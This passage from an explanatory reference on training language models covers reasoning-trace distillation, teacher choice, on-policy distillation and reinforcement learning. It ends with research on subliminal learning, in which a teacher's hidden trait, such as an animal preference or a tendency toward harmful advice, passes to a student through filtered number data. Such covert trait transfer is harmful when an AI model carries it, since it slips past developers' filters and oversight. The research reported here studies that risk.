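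TESSY favours the second explanation, since the student learned from traces in which the teacher had written most of the solution. The bottom left cell of the table above also favours it, because scores fell even though the student wrote its own reasoning and only the final answers came from the teacher.

Results with different teachers support the same conclusion. TESSY's advantage over the teacher's unmodified traces was 1 point with Qwen3-235B, a large model from the student's family, 3 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 17 points with GPT-OSS, the smallest of the three teachers. But similarity in word frequency doesn't explain this order, because R1's responses were about as similar to the student's (0.846) as GPT-OSS's were (0.849).

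Huang and colleagues also trained other students on GPT-OSS traces. The table shows three of these students, each with 8 billion parameters. The base model's scores are calculated from differences the paper reports.

| Student | OJBench before | Teacher's traces | TESSY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | – | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.8 | 8.7 | 25.4 |

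The same teacher improved the weaker students and harmed the strongest, whereas a lack of capacity would have hurt the weaker students most. After training on the teacher's traces, Qwen3-8B was little better than its base model trained on the same traces. Fine-tuning seems to have erased most of what Alibaba's post-training had added, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Unfamiliar text is therefore riskiest for a student that has already gained a lot from post-training. Giving the new data its own system prompt, so that the student could separate it from earlier training, recovered more than half of the lost performance on both LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench.

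A larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained one to two points from the teacher's traces and six to ten from TESSY. Larger students may therefore avoid the harm but still benefit more from familiar text.

The length of the teacher's traces complicates the comparison. They were on average 7,600 tokens longer than TESSY's, and the team stopped the student's reasoning at 40,000 tokens in the tests. Under that limit, even GPT-OSS scored 11 points below TESSY's responses, and it overtook them only with 64,000 tokens. A student trained to reason at the teacher's length may often have reached the limit before finishing. Repeating the tests with a higher limit would show how much of the loss this explains.

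*Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used TESSY as a baseline and got weaker results. It trained students on MATH problems and evaluated them on six tests of arithmetic, logic and code. With TESSY, the average score fell from 55.6 to 54.7 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 41.1 to 35.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores to 46.1 and 37.4, so TESSY prevented most of the loss for the first student but increased it for the second. These students trained for only three passes, about as long as the score in the original TESSY experiment took to return to its starting level after an initial drop.

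### A model's own traces

If unfamiliar text is the problem, a model's own traces should be safer than a stronger model's. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hint Tuning* while trying to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They had the model write traces for the thousand s1 problems, then cut each trace to the shortest opening that let a related model without long reasoning find the answer. They also ran a version with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

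| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| Own traces | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| R1 traces | 43.3 | 26.7 |

The model's own traces gave better results on both tests, but each test has only 30 problems, and these scores appear to come from single attempts. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts, the model trained on its own traces scores 32.7 on HMMT instead of 53.3. Because the score can change by 20 points, a 27-point gap is only weak evidence. Both sets of traces also lowered the AIME score, so training on familiar text did not prevent a decline, although the cuts to the traces may have caused it.

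The main results contain better evidence. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on s1.1, the thousand R1 traces described earlier, and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests.

| Student | Before | After training on s1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 40.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 14B distilled from R1 | 48.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 51.6 | 57.2 |

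The traces helped the three models that had learned to reason from R1's output and harmed the one that hadn't. That model was also the smallest and had the highest starting score, so size and forgetting could explain part of the difference.

### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) varied both the teacher and the student in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had eleven teachers each solve 5,000 mathematics problems three times, then trained five base models separately on each resulting dataset. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for four of the teachers.

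| Student | R1 | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1 | 77.4 | 74.6 | 66.7 |
| *Teacher's own score* | 91.1 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 88.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B had the fourth-best score among the eleven teachers but was the second-worst teacher for every student. Its students scored 10 to 13 points lower than QwQ's, and the gap was about the same for the 3-billion-parameter student as for the 14-billion-parameter one. The students' small size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the largest student should then have trailed by the least.

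The comparison between R1 and Qwen3-8B fits the capacity explanation better. The three smaller Qwen students gained about five points more from Qwen3-8B than from R1, while the largest gained more from R1. But Llama-3.1-8B also did slightly better with R1, even though it was one of the weakest students. It isn't a Qwen model, so Qwen3-8B's output may have been less familiar to it than to the Qwen students.

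### The dispute over small students

The capacity explanation gained much of its influence from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025). They trained ten student models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to MATH problems. They compared the short solutions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the long traces of QwQ-32B-Preview, and a teacher with 3 billion parameters with one with 72 billion. Students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from the long traces or from the larger teacher. For small students, they proposed mixing long and short solutions, or solutions from large and small teachers, and reported that the mixtures worked better than either source alone.

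In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran these comparisons with the published code and data and added the students' scores before this training. In most cases, training had made the student worse, whichever teacher it learned from, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher harmed the student less. They also found that most of the apparent success of a remedy from earlier work, presumably the mixtures, came from training settings that updated the student's parameters fewer times.

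They also objected to the choice of training problems. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers had solved. This isolates the effect of the reasoning but removes a strong teacher's main practical advantage, which is that it can supply correct solutions to more problems, including harder ones.

Kajitsuka and colleagues ran a new test on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as sorting words or closing brackets. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. They then checked whether the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students and lost this advantage with larger students.

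| Comparison | Tasks where training helped | Tasks with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion against 72-billion teacher | 11 | 8 |
| Short solutions against long traces | 10 | 2 |

They conclude that the capacity gap exists but "does not consistently dominate". The evidence on long traces is clear enough, but the results on teacher size seem closer to the original claim than the conclusion suggests, since eight of the eleven tasks support it. However, each task had only about a hundred test questions, and most results come from a single run. When they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, the pattern did not hold up.

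On the two tasks where the teachers differed most, the stronger teacher's students did better than the weaker teacher's or about as well, at every student size. The stronger teacher had also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of its advantage disappeared when both teachers' students trained on the same problems. A developer might therefore get some of the same benefit by drawing more attempts from a cheaper teacher, at least on problems that it sometimes solves.

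The capacity gap is easier to see in pre-training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) studies students that learn to match a teacher's probabilities for every token of ordinary text. With the student's size and data fixed, a better teacher produces a better student up to some point, then a worse one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the best teacher also changes with the amount of training, so a student's capacity doesn't depend only on its size. Neither result determines which model should write reasoning traces. But the experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* also show that the distance between the two models' predictions grows with the teacher's size. A stronger teacher can therefore be harder to imitate partly because its text is less predictable to the student, so the explanation based on predictability overlaps with the capacity gap.

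### How often the student can finish the solution

A more direct way to test whether a student can follow a trace is to show it part of the trace and have it continue. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, call the success rate prefix recovery. They reveal the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a correct trace and sample four continuations from each point, so that

prefix recovery = correct continuations / 12

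The exploratory trace for the problem about a and b near the beginning of this reference is an example. The first quarter contains some trial numbers and the start of an inequality that leads nowhere. At the halfway point, the next step is to rewrite the numerator in terms of a − b. By three quarters, the expression is down to d + 16/d, and only its minimum is left to find. The success counts here are invented.

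| Student | From 25% | From 50% | From 75% | Prefix recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 6/12 = 50% |
| Larger | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 11/12 = 92% |

The small student can minimise d + 16/d but rarely reaches that expression by itself, so the substitution is the hard step. A developer could add an explanation of that step or leave the trace out. If the student had failed even when given the first 75 percent of the trace, the whole approach would probably be too hard for it.

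The team measured recovery on 1,000 correct traces with three Qwen3 students. Half were "fragile", meaning the smallest student had a low success rate on them beforehand, and half were "robust".

| Student | All traces | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.7B | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
| 4B | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

Given the same text, larger students could continue far more of it, which is good evidence that capacity matters within one model family. Some of the gap between fragile and robust traces arises because the team sorted them by the smallest student's performance. Larger students would also solve more of these problems without any help. Sampling each student's answers without the trace as well would separate how much the trace helps from how easy the problem is.

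Li, Guo and colleagues propose using the measure to decide when to use the more expensive distillation that matches the teacher's probabilities. On a mathematics test, that method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points for fragile traces and by 8.8 for the others. Traces that the student can't finish are therefore especially poor for plain imitation, even when they are correct.

### Measurements before choosing a teacher

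A teacher's own score is a weak guide to how well its student will perform. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), which studied a narrow case outside mathematics and code, found a correlation of −0.07 between teachers' and students' scores. The three highest-scoring teachers produced the students ranked 7th, 1st and 10th of eleven. The length of a teacher's explanations was a better guide. The nine teachers whose explanations averaged up to 725 characters all produced usable students, while the students of the two whose explanations averaged more than 1,200 collapsed.

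Before training, a developer should check whether the student has anything to gain from the teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest giving both models the same few worked examples in a prompt and comparing their scores. Training usually helped on tasks where the teachers led by more than 30 points, and it was unreliable on three tasks where they led by 20 to 30. In the rerun, the teachers' lead did not reach 30 points on any mathematics test, and training mostly made the students worse on those tests. The 30-point threshold comes from a small set of models and may not suit others.

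A few hundred sample traces from each candidate then show how many problems it solves and whether its reasoning fits within the student's token limit. The traces can also be used to check how well the text suits the student, but average loss is too crude a measure for this. Of the six teachers that Yang and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B had the traces with the highest loss, 1.36, and produced the worst student. But the traces with the lowest loss, 0.55, came from a teacher whose student ranked second to last, and the best teacher's traces had a loss of 0.65.

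Yang and colleagues combine the loss with each token's rank, which is its place when the student's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least likely.

| Token in the teacher's trace | Probability | Loss | Rank | Rank / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Unusual but plausible | 0.08 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Alien | 0.0005 | 7.6 | 200 | 26 |

A low ratio identifies text that the student could have written but usually wouldn't. For a whole trace, the method divides the sum of the ranks by the sum of the losses, so highly predictable tokens have little influence. Across the five students, the correlation between this ratio and the scores after training averaged 0.86 in magnitude. The student only has to read each trace once, whereas prefix recovery requires twelve continuations. All five students were base models, though, so the ratio still needs testing on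 models like Qwen3-8B, which have already had post-training that further training could undo.

*In Good GRACEs* (2025) presents a score for choosing a teacher, based on the parameter changes that the teacher's text would cause in the student. Choosing within a family of teachers by this score gave a student that was on average within about 1 percent of the best available. With other scores, the gap was at least 3 percent.

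The most reliable check is still a trial run with two or three teachers that compares the trained students with the untrained one, including on tests outside the training subject. Too short a trial can mislead, since a developer who stopped after one pass through the TESSY data would have rejected the dataset that worked best for Qwen3-8B.

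## When a student can outperform its teacher

Some models end up better than anyone they learned from. The clearest example comes from chess, where people and models can be rated on the same scale. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models on games between weak players, and two of the models then played far better than those players.

### A vote among weak chess players

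The team made three training sets from games people played on the website Lichess in 2023, leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The records included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the board or the rules. To rate a model, the team had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

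The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead scores about 93 percent against the weaker player. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

The two successful models did this only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how the software picks from a model's probabilities. At temperature 1, it picks each option with the probability the model assigns. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the most likely option. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that this works like a majority vote among the players in the data.

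Suppose three players reach the same position. Each finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes a favourite blunder.

| | Best move | Blunder X | Blunder Y | Blunder Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model at temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
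| Model at temperature 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Each player's most frequent move is a blunder, but the players favor different blunders, so the best move is the most common across all the players. At temperature 1, the model only reproduces the average of the players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this average can't beat the best player, assuming that each player contributes equally in every position.

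If all three players prefer blunder X, the model learns to play the best move with probability 0.40 and X with probability 0.60. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 then cuts the chance of playing the best move to under 2 percent. A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player and strengthens the ones they share. A single teacher is enough if its mistakes are random, because they spread over many wrong options and the right one remains the most likely.

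For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, sampling at a low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The improvement therefore came largely from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

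The team attributes the third model's failure to too little variety in its training data. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who does. The moves in the three training sets did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But the team could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than a hundred times, which excludes most of the middle game, and three models are too few to establish the pattern. Voting also can't select a move that no player considers, and the researchers stress that they found only a removal of errors, with no sign of new abstract reasoning.

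### How errors can multiply

Theoretical work on imitation had suggested that students would usually do worse than their teachers, and much worse on long tasks, because a mistake puts the student in situations the teacher's solutions never covered.

Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the student's chance of a mistake at each step, measured in situations from the teacher's own solutions. If every mistake cost only one step, the expected loss would be Tε. But a first mistake at step t can spoil all T − t + 1 remaining steps, including t itself. Adding up these losses over all t gives roughly εT²/2. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of the length in this way. The bound is

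student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + T²ε

and some tasks do show quadratic growth. In one such case, the student has to copy the previous symbol of a sequence. If the sequence is all zeros and the student once writes a 1, it goes on copying the 1 until a second slip corrects the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for the expected number of wrong symbols in a case of this kind:

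T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε

With one mistake per thousand steps, the formula gives these results.

| Length | Wrong symbols if mistakes don't spread | Wrong symbols when copying | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

A sequence a hundred times as long contains about five thousand times as many errors. Errors could multiply in the same way in a long reasoning trace if the student drops a minus sign and its training data contains no examples of finding and correcting such a mistake.

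Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The student attempts the task, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on these corrections along with all earlier ones. After several rounds, it has practised recovering from its own mistakes. The student's extra error then grows as uTε, where u is the most error that one wrong step can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover quickly, u is small and the growth is linear in T. If recovery is impossible after one wrong step, u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

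Fourteen years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation is often safer than this analysis suggests. The older bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra instead asked how well a student does after training on n complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss in supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

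shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of candidate students that training can choose among and R is the largest total reward for one attempt. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4 percentage points. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for ten steps and for ten thousand. For a real network, counting every possible setting of the parameters would make N so large that the formula said nothing useful, but the shortfall would still not depend on length.

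The proof works with whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the student first departs from the teacher, both are in the same situations, so the chance of any departure is the same whether the student or the teacher generates the attempt. The student loses at most R by departing, however many steps follow.

The result holds only if the student uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step earns its own reward, R grows with the length, and so does the shortfall. The number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the length if the student learns a separate rule for each step or the teacher chooses at random. A reasoning model does choose its tokens at random, but on a mathematics problem it usually gets a single reward for the final answer, so the shortfall still doesn't depend on the length. Halving the shortfall may, however, take four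 times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

The condition most likely to fail is that one of the candidate students matches the teacher exactly. A small student may be unable to reproduce a much larger teacher, whatever its parameters. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of that case to others. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse on longer tasks. On text generation, the results were similar but less clear.

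### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, which offers a training service, describes a simple version.

1. The student writes its own solution to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the solution and calculates, at every position, the probability it would have given to the token that the student wrote. It generates nothing itself, so this takes a single pass through the text.
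3. The software gives each token the score ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

The goal is to minimise the average, over the student's own solutions, of

Σₜ [ln p_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

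where x is the problem and yₜ the token at position t. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, usually called reverse KL. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the divergence in the other direction. It penalises a student for failing to predict what the teacher writes, while reverse KL penalises it for writing what the teacher would not.

Suppose the problem is 7 × 8 + 2 and the student writes "7 × 8 = 54, so the total is 56." The probabilities below are invented.

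| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "54" | 0.30 | 0.001 | −5.70 |
| "total" | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| "56" | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

The final answer should be 58, but "56" gets almost no penalty because it follows correctly from 54. Nearly all of the correction goes to the token where the mistake happened. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the attempt one low reward, without identifying which token caused the failure. Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real solution to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic, and the teacher penalised the words that began this approach but not the wrong final answer.

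On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent. The company estimates that more fine-tuning would have needed about two million examples to reach the same score. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used one-ninth as much computing if the examples already existed, and one-thirtieth as much if a teacher still had to write them. These ratios are rough because the two-million figure comes from extending a trend line well past the measured data.

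Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains a measured comparison, which Thinking Machines reproduces. All three rows describe a small Qwen3 model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher output | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning added | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation added | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

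On-policy distillation scored higher with a tenth of the GPU hours. Like most comparisons of this kind, this one excludes the compute used to create the teacher.

A student trained to match its teacher can slightly surpass it, as an early experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) shows. The teacher was Google's FLAN-T5 Large, fine-tuned on GSM8K, and the student was the same model without that fine-tuning. The teacher solved 20.5 percent of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4 percent before distillation. After distillation, the student outperformed the teacher, and the versions that trained on the student's own text did best.

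Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tried to push the student past the teacher on purpose. Their method, ExOPD, compares the teacher with a reference model, often the student before training, and continues in the direction in which the teacher differs from it. The target is

ln p_target = ln p_teacher + (λ − 1)(ln p_teacher − ln p_reference)

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 1, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8. With λ = 1.5, the target becomes 0.89.

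The team took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained copies of it by reinforcement learning in separate fields such as mathematics and code, and used the copies as teachers for the original. ExOPD was the only method tested that produced a single student better than all of its teachers. This result makes sense if reinforcement learning moved each copy in a useful direction but stopped too early. The method exaggerates the difference between the teacher and the reference model, including any flaws that are part of that difference.

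### Where the method falls short

Later work found less impressive results. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three students with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores over ten mathematics tests. The teacher averaged 59.0.

| Student | Before | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning | Combined method |
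|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 31.7 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 40.0 |

Students trained with on-policy distillation improved quickly, then levelled off or declined, and having them write more solutions per problem did not help. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving the students, and two of the three ended with higher scores than they had with distillation. With ExOPD, Qwen3-4B scored only 0.6 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation and stayed below the teacher.

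These results don't necessarily conflict with Alibaba's. Qwen3-4B started less than 13 points behind its teacher, and on-policy distillation closed about three quarters of that gap. DeepSeek's student was 27 points behind and gained fewer than 4. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difference between model families, since a teacher's token-by-token scores are less useful when the student reasons in another style. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't met in training, not just score higher.

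*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with training a student on text it writes itself. If the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.001, it writes that token about once in a thousand tries. The rest of the time, training only lowers the probability of the token the student wrote, and most of the freed probability goes to other tokens the student already favours. Training can therefore penalise the student's choices repeatedly without ever showing it a better one.

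In one run, the student and teacher differed on the token that ends a text. The penalty on the student's end token was so large that it also disrupted learning at other positions, since all positions share the same parameters. As training continued, the student stopped ending its solutions and repeated itself. The measure of agreement did not reveal the problem because the student's predictions still closely matched the teacher's, probably because repeated text is easy for any model to predict.

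Fine-tuning on the teacher's text first helps prevent this, because it raises the probability of tokens that the student would otherwise never try. Thinking Machines recommends the same order and used it in the experiment above. Zhang, Liao and colleagues also switched from reverse to forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, which raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Jin, Min and colleagues, reverse KL also makes the student's output less varied and gives unstable guidance where the teacher is unsure.

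### Solving more problems or solving them more reliably

A student can raise its score by solving new problems or by succeeding more often on problems it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by giving models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. An invented example with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

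| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who reads one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B. In the experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning likewise solved more problems than their base models when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, code and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily.

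A model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it rarely got right. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The pattern was the same on code, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass every test.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student solved clearly more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation gives the student new patterns of reasoning from the teacher, while the reinforcement learning they tested only makes better use of what the base model can already do. *Qwen3 Technical Report* also credits distillation with higher pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. The DeepSeek result is the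 best evidence against the view that traces only activate existing abilities, but that student was trained on 800,000 traces, so the result is weak evidence about training on a thousand.

The comparison covers only one distilled model. It is also less even than it looks, because that model's training traces came from a teacher that had gone through far more reinforcement learning than the small models the distilled model was compared with. Yue and colleagues also left open whether longer training would change the result.

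Newer data suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's range. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 on all six competition tests, including from 43.3 to 65.0 on AIME 2025. The average over the six tests rose from 51.5 to 66.6, compared with 62.2 after on-policy distillation. For DeepSeek's 1.5B student, the average rose by only about two points, and pass@16 fell on one test. Sixteen attempts may also be too few to reveal a crossing that Yue and colleagues often saw only after more attempts. The 2025 finding is best read as describing the training runs of that time rather than a general limit on reinforcement learning.

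### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Imitation discourages a good step that the teacher would be unlikely to take, whereas reinforcement learning can encourage it. Suppose the student takes a correct step to which it gives a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.001. On-policy distillation scores the step at −5.7, the same as the wrong token "54" above. Reinforcement learning with a verifier compares only the final answer with the known result, so it makes the step more likely if the solution succeeds. The teacher's probabilities don't affect this reward, so the teacher's level no longer limits the student.

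Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, first trained on a small set of filtered reasoning traces from the much smaller QwQ-32B. The team kept this stage short to teach the model how to reason at length without making its habits too hard to change. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 new problems then raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

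Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter model, described earlier, trailed its teacher, R1, after fine-tuning but overtook it after reinforcement learning.

A student can also outperform a teacher twice its size. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, the teacher scored 25.6 on HMMT 2025. The student, Qwen3-4B, scored 23.6 after on-policy distillation, 27.4 after reinforcement learning and 28.9 with a method that combines the two. The combined method runs reinforcement learning as usual but, in successful attempts, gives more weight to the tokens that the teacher favours. Failed attempts get the ordinary penalty, because the extra weight would penalise the student most for the tokens that the teacher favours most. When the team applied the weighting to failed attempts too, Qwen3-4B's average over the ten tests fell by 8.8 points.

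Imitation is still useful as a first stage, because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward. If a student solves a problem in one of a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a correct one. If imitation raises the student's success rate to 5 percent, that probability rises to 56 percent. This helps explain why distillation beat reinforcement learning alone in DeepSeek's comparison of 32-billion-parameter models.

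The teacher's ability stops limiting the student only where something other than the teacher can judge the answers. If the teacher is also the judge, its errors of judgment limit the student, and a weak judge may accept a student that has learned little but style, like the imitation models of 2023. In mathematics, programs can check even new results. By 2026 models had proved results that no person had written down. In October of that year, for example, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, two standard assumptions about how fast algorithms can be. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

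### The same reasoning for human-written solutions

The chess games were human demonstrations, so the voting effect doesn't require the teacher to be a model. It should work best when many writers make different mistakes in similar situations. Collections of worked solutions often lack this variety, because most problems have a single solution that someone has already corrected. Their main weakness is missing reasoning, and voting can't restore a step that every writer left out. When several people solve the same problem, they may differ more in wording than in method, and a low temperature would then mainly select the most common phrasing.

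The problem of unfamiliar situations is also worse with human-written text. A finished solution contains no mistakes to recover from, and a group of writers is a random teacher that a single student is unlikely to match exactly. DAgger's remedy is expensive when people make the corrections. The Thinking Machines experiment used about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, or 308,000 in total. If a reader paid $50 an hour needed 15 minutes to find the errors in each attempt, the corrections would cost $3.9 million. The readers would mark a few wrong steps per attempt, whereas a teacher model scores every token.

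Reinforcement learning lets a student surpass human teachers in the same way as model teachers, provided that a program can check the answers. Humans then supply the problems, the reference answers and a starting point from which the student sometimes succeeds. Expert solutions look better as a starting point than their single-attempt scores suggest, because training on the expanded expert solutions of Mendes and colleagues raised pass@128 even where pass@1 did not improve.

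## What students inherit that filters miss

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that are unrelated to the problems it trains on, such as a preference or a tendency to give harmful advice. Developers filter teacher output by checking the answers or looking for unwanted content, but since 2025 several groups have found traits that get past both kinds of filter.

### A preference in lists of numbers

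Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which later appeared in *Nature*. In their main experiment, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) gave the teacher a strong liking for one animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed any explicit reference to the animal. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, then asked the copy for its favourite animal. It tended to name the teacher's animal.

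*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. The filter kept only answers consisting of three-digit numbers and separators, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent with its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9 percent when both training and testing used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. A preference for dolphins did not transfer in the main tests, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

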